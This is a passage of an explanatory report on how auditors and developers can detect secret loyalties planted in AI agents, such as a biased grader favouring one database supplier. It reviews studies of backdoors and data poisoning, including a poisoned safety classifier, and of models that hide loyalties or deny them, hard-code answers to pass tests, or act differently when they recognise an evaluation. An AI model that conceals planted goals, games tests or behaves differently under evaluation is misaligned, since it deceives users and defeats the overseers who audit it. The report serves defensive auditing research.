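These figures measure how often an alarm was correct, so they aren't comparable with the 17% from questioning. It is better to compare what each method found. Reading 100 conversations from each mixture found at least one real loyalty example every time, while asking each of the resulting models 450 fixed questions without the politician's name found none. A sample of 100 from each mixture should contain about 12, 6 and 3 loyalty conversations respectively, so the reviewer gave its top rating to between a third and a half of them.

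A random sample of 100 conversations would not be enough if the loyalty set made up a much smaller share of the training data. If it supplied one conversation in a thousand, the sample would include none of them about nine times out of ten. A developer would need to rate many more conversations, which is practical with a small model. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker could write training data that looks harmless to a reviewer.

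The three mixtures also help test whether the number of tilted examples matters more than their share. Lamerton and Roger kept the number of exposures to loyalty conversations at about 48,000 and added more ordinary material to lower the share. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of suitable conversations. Chance could explain these differences, so quartering the share made little difference here. Banerjee and Aarne cite a similar finding for an earlier stage of training, in which about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Both results suggest that a supplier of a small part of a large training set could still influence the model, but neither involves rewards.

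Reading training texts would probably work much less well against a biased grader. Lamerton and Roger planted the loyalty with example conversations that contained the harmful behavior itself, a model encouraging political violence. With a biased grader, an agent might make a thousand attempts at web applications, 300 of them on Alder, and receive slightly higher scores for those 300. Every attempt would be ordinary work, with the same text as under a fair grader, so a reviewer who rates each text for concern would give all of them a 1.

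The evidence would be in the grader and the scores. A line of code that checks for Alder's name is easy to recognise, unlike a rubric line that favours Alder without naming it. If the bias comes from a buggy copy of Birch, neither the grader nor the transcripts contain anything improper, and the developer would have to notice that attempts on Birch fail for reasons the real service would not cause.

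### When the act is harmless and common

Auditing a model for a hidden loyalty that affects which database it chooses is in some ways easier than auditing for one that leads it to encourage violence. It is also harder, because Petri's judges, like OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents, would not flag the choice as alarming.

A preference for one database supplier is easier to detect because it doesn't depend on a rare situation. An auditor of the politician's models sees no sign of the loyalty unless the conversation contains an extremist supporter of A. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible principal with every plausible condition, but they consider a full search too expensive at perhaps 20 conversations per combination. One set of database tasks tests all the suppliers at once. After a model has built a hundred applications, the auditor can count how often it chose Alder,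 Birch and every other company, including companies the auditor hadn't thought of.

Those shares are hard to interpret. Lamerton and Roger's untrained models never produced a confirmed admission of loyalty to A under fixed questioning, so even one such admission is strong evidence. But a single choice of Alder shows nothing. Lamerton and Roger collected 30 answers per technique, which would be far too few to tell a share of 40% from an ordinary 30%.

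Concealment may be less of a problem with an agent trained on a bonus for Alder, because the bonus teaches it only to choose Alder, whereas most of the models in these audits had some training to keep their secret. The agent might name Alder openly when asked for a recommendation. But it would have no text from which to learn that somebody had paid for the preference, so if asked why it recommends Alder, it would probably give ordinary technical reasons.

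*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on which hidden behaviours an auditor finds easily. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI investigator audit each model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The investigator reliably found models that promoted themselves, because they did so in everyday answers. It rarely found models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, since it had no reason to pose as one.

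A preference for Alder would be as frequent as the self-promotion, but it would stand out less. An investigator would first have to suspect it, and the investigator in *AuditBench* often failed to suspect the right behavior. Some of the models in *AuditBench* passed impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers directly into the code. One tool gave the investigator a strong hint by pointing to the formats used in programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model might do better.

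Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned from demonstrations. The hardest group to audit had been trained on demonstrations and given the more effective concealment training, and the average success rate across all tools for this group was 22.2%. A reward resembles demonstrations more than documents, because it reinforces choices without describing them. This suggests that a preference learned from rewards would be among the harder cases to audit, but none of the 56 models acquired its behaviour through a supplier's grader.

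An informal test shows how an auditor can look for a commercial loyalty without relying on the model to admit it. *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI* (2026) is a participant's account of a hackathon at which the organisers supplied models with unknown loyalties. Asked directly, one 7-billion-parameter model denied having any. The participant then gave it business and legal scenarios that differed only in the company's name. The model recommended strict regulatory scrutiny for one company, but for the other it made excuses for market concentration and suggested public relations strategies. The account does not give the number of trials, so it illustrates the method but does not measure how well it works.

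### Looking inside the model

A model may not reveal a loyalty in conversation, so several groups have looked for it in the model's internal activity. *Telling FIBS* (2026) notes that comparisons between internal detectors and monitors that read only a model's text have so far given mixed results. The best tool in *AuditBench* had a helper model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. It raised the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0% without using the audited model's internal activity. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than plain chat on models with stronger concealment training. One of these tools, meant to make models more honest, led them to confess to faults they didn't have.

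The most direct attempt to find a favoured entity is *LoyalLens*, a small hackathon project from July 2026. It compares the internal activity of a loyal model with that of a control model trained on the same material, apart from about 120 tokens in the answers. A simple detector told the two apart perfectly, even on prompts that never mentioned the favoured entity. Lamerton and Roger had used fixed questions on a model from the same family and found nothing unless the auditor knew the entity's name, though the two projects used different entities and measures of success.

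A developer auditing a commercial model would not have a control copy that was identical except for the loyalty. A developer who had one would already know where to look. Each principal also needed its own detector, and the signal for one fictional company didn't carry over to another. The detector could therefore help confirm a suspicion about Alder, but not search through thousands of suppliers.

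*LoyalLens* also tests what kind of loyalty a model has by splitting its preference for the principal into a constant part and a part that grows with what the principal stands to gain. The loyal models showed mainly the constant part, and did not favour the principal more strongly when more was at stake. A small fixed bonus for choosing Alder would presumably have a similar effect, because the bonus is the same whether the contract is worth ten dollars or ten million.

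Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, try to bring out a model's hidden behaviour by training it further on open examples of the suspected behaviour, updating only a small random fraction of the weights. A model that already has the tendency learns it readily, while one that doesn't has too few trainable weights to learn it. They built five pairs of models, in each of which one model misbehaved only when told that nobody would review its answers. Ten questioning methods couldn't tell the models in a pair apart, but further training of 5% of the weights did so for all five pairs.

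The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models, including the one that favoured Anthropic's researchers, from the original model they came from. However, Kane and colleagues had selected models whose behaviour was already fairly clear, and they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

An auditor can run this kind of test without knowing the trigger, but must already suspect a particular behaviour. The auditor could train one copy of an agent on examples of choosing Alder and another on examples of choosing Birch, then compare how quickly each learned. Faster learning with Alder would show an existing tendency towards it. An ordinary preference that came from Alder's popularity or documentation would presumably speed up learning too, so the test could measure the preference but not show that anyone had planted it.

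*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that works without knowing the trigger or suspecting a particular behavior. It trains a public reference model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary text, then looks for places where the two still differ. The reference model should learn everything the suspect normally does, but not what it does in rare situations missing from that text. The method detected backdoors, reward hacking and censorship of particular topics. It might miss a steady preference for Alder, which is easy to count because it appears in ordinary choices of database. If the training text included such choices, the reference model could learn the preference too.

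### Four layers of defence

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues review four existing kinds of defence against secret loyalties and find gaps in all of them. They are optimistic because a loyalty has to favour somebody, which gives defenders something specific to test.

The first defence is monitoring the training data. Kwon and colleagues consider it insufficient to inspect the data's content, because innocent-looking text can pass on a trait, and an attacker can spread an attack over several training stages so that each looks harmless.

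A second approach is to test the model's behaviour. Kwon and colleagues recommend listing priority principals, testing the model in scenarios where those principals' interests are at stake, and including matched controls, such as the other politicians Lamerton and Roger used. Kwon and colleagues worry that a model may recognise a test and behave well during it. This is less of a concern for an agent that has only learned to choose Alder, because nothing in its training distinguished tests from real work.

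A third option is to examine whether an entity has a special influence on the model's decisions compared with similar entities. Kwon and colleagues expect this influence to be hard to separate from the effect of ordinary knowledge about the entity. The problem is probably worse for companies like Alder, since an agent that has used a product in thousands of attempts will have learned a lot about it for legitimate reasons.

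The last layer is monitoring during use, which can restrict a loyal model to subtle, low-stakes acts. That would be valuable against a model working for a hostile state, but less so against one that favors a particular database, since that choice is already subtle and low-stakes. The monitor itself may also be compromised. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, and suggest obtaining monitors independently of the systems being monitored.

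Banerjee and Aarne also recommend auditable records of what data went into training and where it came from. For training environments, these records could link each task and grader version to the supplier and contractor who wrote it. They wouldn't reveal a tilt by themselves, but if an agent's choices raised a suspicion about Alder, the developer would know whose graders to read first.

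## How a planted preference would show, and how to test for it across developers

Someone auditing a commercial agent hasn't been told which preference, if any, was planted, and usually can't see the training data. The auditor can see only the agent's work, such as the programs it writes, the shops it buys from and the sources it cites. A planted preference for Alder would affect this work, but so would many innocent causes, and a useful test has to distinguish the planted preference from those causes.

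### Signs in an agent's work

| Sign | What an auditor might see | An innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual default | A coding agent installs Alder where most other agents install Birch | Alder's tool has clearer instructions |
| Replaced choice | The user's program runs on Birch, and the agent returns it running on Alder | Birch doesn't support the programming language the user asked for |
| Staying with a worse supplier | A shopping agent keeps buying from a shop that charges more | The agent overlooks small price differences, or the cheaper shop blocks it |
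| Uneven persistence | After a failed connection, the agent retries Alder four times but Birch only once | Alder's error message explains what to fix |
| One-sided sources | A research agent cites newspapers from one political side | The other side's newspapers charge for access |
| Mismatched reasons | The agent says it chose Alder for its price, although Birch is cheaper | Models often give plausible reasons that had little to do with the choice |

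Trivial details can produce an unusual default. Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard in which each tool has a name, a description and a list of input fields. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave models from five developers a choice between tools that differed in only one such detail. When the recipient field in one of two otherwise identical email tools was named "recipient_id" instead of "to", the models chose that tool 1–10% of the time. When the field was named "receiver", they chose it 35–51% of the time. Real tools vary widely in their fields, and 169 tools named "send_email" had 78 different sets of them. A company could therefore lose most of its agent customers because of one field name, even if no one had rewarded models for choosing its rival.

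Companies can also attract agents without changing their training. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to shopping agents. The product's share of purchases rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the agent, and by almost 24 points in the most successful case.

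The same experiments show why paying slightly too much is weak evidence of a planted preference. When one of several otherwise identical products cost 1% less, GPT-4o missed it more than a quarter of the time. It made far fewer mistakes when the discount was 10%, so an agent that regularly pays 30% extra deserves more attention. Even then, the agent may not have access to the cheaper shop. Barber and Denain mention that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site.

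A tester can easily check whether an agent keeps trying one product longer than another when it fails, although a benchmark like VIBench, which scores only finished code, would not detect this. The tester could make simulated copies of Alder and Birch fail with the same error message and count how often the agent retries each before switching. If the copies differ only in name, a consistent difference in retries must come from the name.

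A mismatched reason is probably the weakest sign, because a model's explanation is generated text rather than a record of how it chose. Chu and Hou read the explanations in all 21 cases where a model picked the well-known skincare brand over a better product. None mentioned a feature that wasn't in the prompt. An explanation can therefore stick to the facts in the prompt and still omit the influence of the brand name. Changing those facts is more informative than reading the explanation. If the agent first justifies choosing Alder by its price, then by its reliability once Birch becomes cheaper, price was not the deciding reason.

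Signs of a preference are more suspicious when they favour the same company across different kinds of agent. For example, an awkward field name can explain why agents avoid Birch as a tool, but not why a research agent avoids articles that praise Birch.

### Building the test

An auditor checking whether any company has an unexplained advantage in coding agents' choices should list the candidates before running any tests, because some names will stand out by chance. Good candidates include companies that own shares in environment suppliers and companies that partner with or belong to an AI developer. For research agents, the list would include governments, political parties and news outlets.

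A test should compare each candidate with several rivals of similar age, popularity, price and quality of documentation. Invented companies make poor rivals because models choose almost any real name over an invented one when nothing else differs. Using a single real rival is also risky, since a loyalty can spill over to similar names, as Lamerton and Roger found with politicians.

The auditor then needs two kinds of task. In open tasks, such as building the restaurant-booking application, the user never mentions databases, and the auditor counts which ones the agent installs. In comparison tasks, the agent sees Alder and Birch side by side, and the auditor swaps their names and their order. The two entries must match in everything else the agent can see, including the names of input fields.

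Open tasks, where the model has to name a database itself, are essential because some models choose from a list almost entirely by order. In some of the comparisons by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Plus's choices depended only on a tool's position in the list. Averaged over both orders, such a model picks Alder 50% of the time, even if it would favour Alder in an open task.

The test should include some tasks that only one of the tools can do. When a request included a second recipient and only one email tool had a field for it, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. An agent that picks Alder for a job only Birch can do would behave very differently from these models.

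Next, the auditor makes Alder more expensive until the agent drops it. A conditional logit model can turn the results into a price. It gives each option a score based on its attributes and converts differences in score into probabilities of being chosen. If the score depends on the logarithm of the price, then

price premium = exp(name effect ÷ price sensitivity) − 1

The premium is how much more Alder can charge than Birch before the agent chooses each equally often. In the earlier name-swap example, the agent chose Alder 65% of the time, which corresponds to a name effect of ln(0.65 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.62. Allouah and colleagues estimated a price sensitivity of 1.62 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.19 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At those sensitivities, the same name effect would let Alder charge 46% more than Birch with Claude Sonnet 4 and 33% more with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The auditor therefore has to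 measure each model's price sensitivity before comparing how strongly models prefer Alder.

A large premium alone does not suggest planting. In the mock shop, an "Overall Pick" badge offset a 92% price increase for Claude Sonnet 4. The formula also assumes that agents respond smoothly to price, which they may not. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes something closer to a threshold, where further price cuts add little once an option is clearly cheaper. In the skincare experiments, a discount of about 7.3% was enough for an unknown brand to win half the time. Testing a range of actual prices, with Birch 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% cheaper, is safer than relying on the formula. The auditor can vary quality similarly, for example by changing the error rates in the two companies' documentation.

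The auditor runs the same tasks on models from many developers and on successive versions of each, using the same agent software where possible. The models should keep their normal sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much their answers vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier results. At the lowest setting, a model that normally gives the one-word answer "Alder" 55% of the time would give that answer every time.

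A sudden change in a model's preferences between versions does not prove that the developer planted them. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, sales in the mock shop shifted substantially between products, and the position the model favoured moved from the bottom row to the top.

Finally, the auditor compares each model with all the others. VIBench uses unaffiliated models as controls, but if the principal is an independent company like Alder, every model can serve as a control for the rest. Suppose nine of ten models choose Alder between 25% and 34% of the time, with an average of 30%. If the tenth chooses it 35% of the time, a large enough sample will show that the difference from 30% is real, but 35% is not very unusual given how much the other models vary, whereas 52% would be.

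Even a gap of that size can have ordinary causes. In the mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. The auditor should therefore calculate the same gap for several hundred products that nobody suspects. If, for one in ten of them, one AI model chooses the product 20 points more often than the others do, a gap of 22 points for Alder is unremarkable.

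### How many choices the test needs

The number of independent choices needed in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

Here p is the baseline share and q is the share the auditor wants to distinguish from it. The value of z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate the auditor accepts, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the test's power (its chance of detecting a real difference), and is 0.84 for 80%. For shares of 30% and 35%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,370 choices in each group.

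An auditor who tests 200 candidates this way should expect about ten false alarms even if nobody has planted anything. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. That raises z₁ to 3.66 and the number of choices required to about 3,550. The table gives the number required for other differences.

| Baseline share and share to detect | One candidate | 200 candidates |
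|---|---|---|
| 30% and 35% | 1,370 | 3,550 |
| 30% and 40% | 350 | 910 |
| 30% and 50% | 90 | 230 |
| 3% and 8% | 320 | 830 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 | 5,980 |

A five-point gain is much easier to detect for a small company than for a popular one, because a low share varies less by chance. The required sample also grows more slowly than the number of tests. If the auditor tests ten models for 200 candidates each, the number of tests rises to 2,000, but the sample needed to distinguish a 30% share from a 35% share rises only to about 4,470.

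A first screening can use a less strict correction, like the one Catal and colleagues used for VIBench, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the positive results rather than trying to prevent every one. The auditor could then retest only the flagged names with new prompts. If eight names were left, a Bonferroni correction would require about 2,240 new choices per group.

Without a correction for multiple comparisons, noise can look like a finding even in large samples. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine models on a test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 possible pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer statistically significant.

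These numbers hold only if the choices are independent, and repeated answers to one prompt are not. An auditor who asks the same question 1,370 times learns precisely how the agent answers that question, but almost nothing about how it chooses databases in general. If the question's wording suits Alder, as the request for something faster suited Bun, it affects every answer.

Related prompts cause the same problem. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages made the estimated uncertainty in a model's score about three times as large. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 9,622 questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Likewise, fifty wordings of the restaurant-booking request give far less information than requests from fifty different applications.

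Repeats still help a little. If the auditor collects m answers to each prompt, and r is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, then

prompts needed = 1,370 × [1 + (m − 1) × r] ÷ m

If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6, collecting five answers per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed from 1,370 to about 930, but raises the total number of answers to more than 4,600. Twenty answers per prompt would still require about 850 prompts, and no number of repeats can bring that below about 820. Writing more tasks is usually better than collecting more answers per prompt.

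The analysis also has to keep related answers together. For VIBench, Catal and colleagues estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling prompts at random from their data and recalculating the result. They kept all five answers to a prompt together, and all the files from an agent run.

Giving all the models the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because some prompts make any model more likely to choose Alder. If two models' choices have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt halves the number needed to about 690.

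### Preferences that depend on the setting

An average can hide a strong preference. Suppose an agent chooses Alder 80% of the time in Python web projects, which make up a tenth of the test, and 30% of the time elsewhere. Its overall share is 35%, so an auditor who looks only at the total again needs about 1,370 choices per group to notice anything. Testing ten settings separately for 200 candidates means 2,000 comparisons, but 80% is so far from 30% that roughly 40 choices in each setting are enough, or 400 in total. (The formula is only approximate for such small samples.)

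This works only if the auditor divides the tasks by the factor the preference depends on, which could be the programming language, the user's country, the kind of company or the wording of the request. Wording can have a large effect. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute in which models' scores for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, differed by 24 points depending on whether the prompt was a question.

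A preference might also appear only in the supplier's simulated workspace. Usually only the developer and the supplier can test for that. Finding such a preference there would be a good reason to inspect the grader.

A different problem arises if the agent notices that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026) showed twelve models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. In each commercial family, the newest model did best.

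The benchmark measures whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they consider the possibility unprompted or behave differently as a result. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that in one alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts. Evidence is mixed on whether suspecting a test changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's internal sense of being tested altered its behaviour, though the direction varied between models. It also cites work on open models in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on their answers.

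A small training bonus for choosing Alder gives an agent no reason to hide its preference when it recognizes a test. The agent might even show the preference more strongly in a test than in real use, because most tests use simulated workspaces like the ones it was trained in. The auditor can check by running the same task in an obviously artificial workspace and in a copy of a real project. If the agent chooses Alder equally often in both, recognizing the test probably doesn't affect its choice.

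Recorded conversations can make a test more realistic, but every model should start from the same recordings. In one comparison in EvalDetectBench, all six judge models rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The differences between model families persisted after other models rewrote the last nine messages.

### When several developers buy the same environment

The one major weakness of comparing models is that it misses preferences they share. Many training environments probably go to several developers, because suppliers charge much more for exclusive sale.

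Suppose all ten models would normally choose Alder 30% of the time, and a shared environment raises this to 38% in the seven whose developers bought it. Each of the seven is then 2.7 points above the average of the other nine models, while each of the three unaffected models is 6.2 points below the average of its other nine. This comparison would make three models look biased against Alder, when seven are biased towards it. If all ten developers had bought the environment, every difference would be zero.

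Agreement between models does not show that they were trained in the same environment, because similar training text could also explain it, as it could for the tools that Blankenstein and colleagues tested. To detect a preference that came from a shared environment, an auditor needs to compare the models with others that were never trained in it.

The easiest comparison for outsiders is between a model and its older versions. If Alder's share rose from 30% to 38% in the first models trained after the environment went on sale, the environment could be the cause. But Alder may have become more popular in the same year, and newer training text would reflect that. The comparison is more convincing if Alder's documentation and number of customers barely changed in that time, or if similar companies' shares stayed the same.

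Models whose developers never bought the environment are a better comparison, because they learned from text of the same period. But it is hard to be sure they are unaffected, since a developer may have copied the preference by training its model on the outputs of another company's model. Anyone can read the training tasks of models built from open recipes, but many of these models start from a base model whose training data is secret.

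Purchase records would help most if developers bought the environment at different times. If one bought it in January, another in April and a third in September, the preference should appear in each developer's next model and not before. Alder's growing popularity would not produce that pattern. No outsider has these records, and each developer has only its own. The records also don't show whether a developer used the environment for reinforcement learning, and the supplier's invoice might not name a product company that helped build it.

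The strongest test is to train the model again without the environment. The developer starts two sets of training runs from the same saved model and leaves the environment out of one set, along with any training examples taken from recorded attempts in it. If Alder's share varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting an effect of 8 points requires about four runs in each set, and detecting an effect of 5 points requires about seven. That would be very expensive for a large model, so a developer would probably use a smaller model or repeat only the last part of the training.

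The developer could also test which part of the environment is responsible by swapping the names of the simulated services and training again. The copy of Alder is now called Birch, and vice versa. If the grader has a bonus for the name Alder, the agent will still learn to prefer Alder. If the original copy of Birch was full of bugs, those bugs now affect the service called Alder, and the agent will learn to prefer Birch.

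Developers can often find a biased grader without training a model. They can take stored attempts, swap the names Alder and Birch throughout, and grade them again. If the grader is a program that gives Alder an extra 0.02, the difference will show on the first successful attempt. A judging model's scores vary between readings, but if the standard deviation of the differences is 0.1, about 200 attempts are enough to detect a bonus of 0.02. Regrading should be routine, because it takes far less work than collecting the thousands of choices an outsider would need. It would not catch a bug in the copy of Birch, so developers should also run the same scripted steps on both copies and on the real services.

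### Finding out who planted it

Each test needs different access and answers a different question.

| Test | Who could run it | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Counting choices, exchanging names, varying price and quality | Anyone who can use the models | The agent prefers Alder, and how strongly |
| Comparing successive versions | Anyone, while the older models are available | When the preference appeared |
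| Matching preferences with purchase dates | A regulator with access to several developers' records | Whether the preference follows a shared environment |
| Regrading stored attempts with the names exchanged | The developer or the supplier | Whether the grader favours Alder |
| Training without the environment | The developer | Whether the environment causes the preference |
| Checking edit histories, messages and payments | The companies involved, or a regulator or court that can demand the records | Who introduced the bias, and why |

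Outsiders can establish that a preference exists and is unusual, but they cannot find out where it came from. Even a developer that has traced the preference to one environment may not know whether anyone planted it. The cause could be a contractor's personal taste or a buggy copy of Birch. A competitor could also add a clumsy bonus for Alder, hoping that somebody would find it and blame Alder.

The grader's edit history could show who wrote the relevant line and when, but that may not prove a covert loyalty. If Alder openly helped build the copy of its own service, it would be normal for an Alder employee to have written part of the grader. Proof would require evidence of intent, such as a payment for the bonus, and of concealment, such as a message asking the supplier not to mention it.

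Banerjee and Aarne recommend two measures to the US government that could also help developers deal with planted commercial preferences, although they designed them for threats to national security. The first is a series of exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models. If some of the exercises planted a small preference for a supplier, developers would learn how often their own tests miss one. The second is a centre where AI developers and security agencies share information about threats. A developer that found a biased grader could warn other buyers of the same environment through the centre. Those buyers would be unlikely to find the problem by comparing their models with one another.

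A developer can correct the grader, remove the affected attempts from its training data and retrain the model while the investigation into who planted the preference continues.
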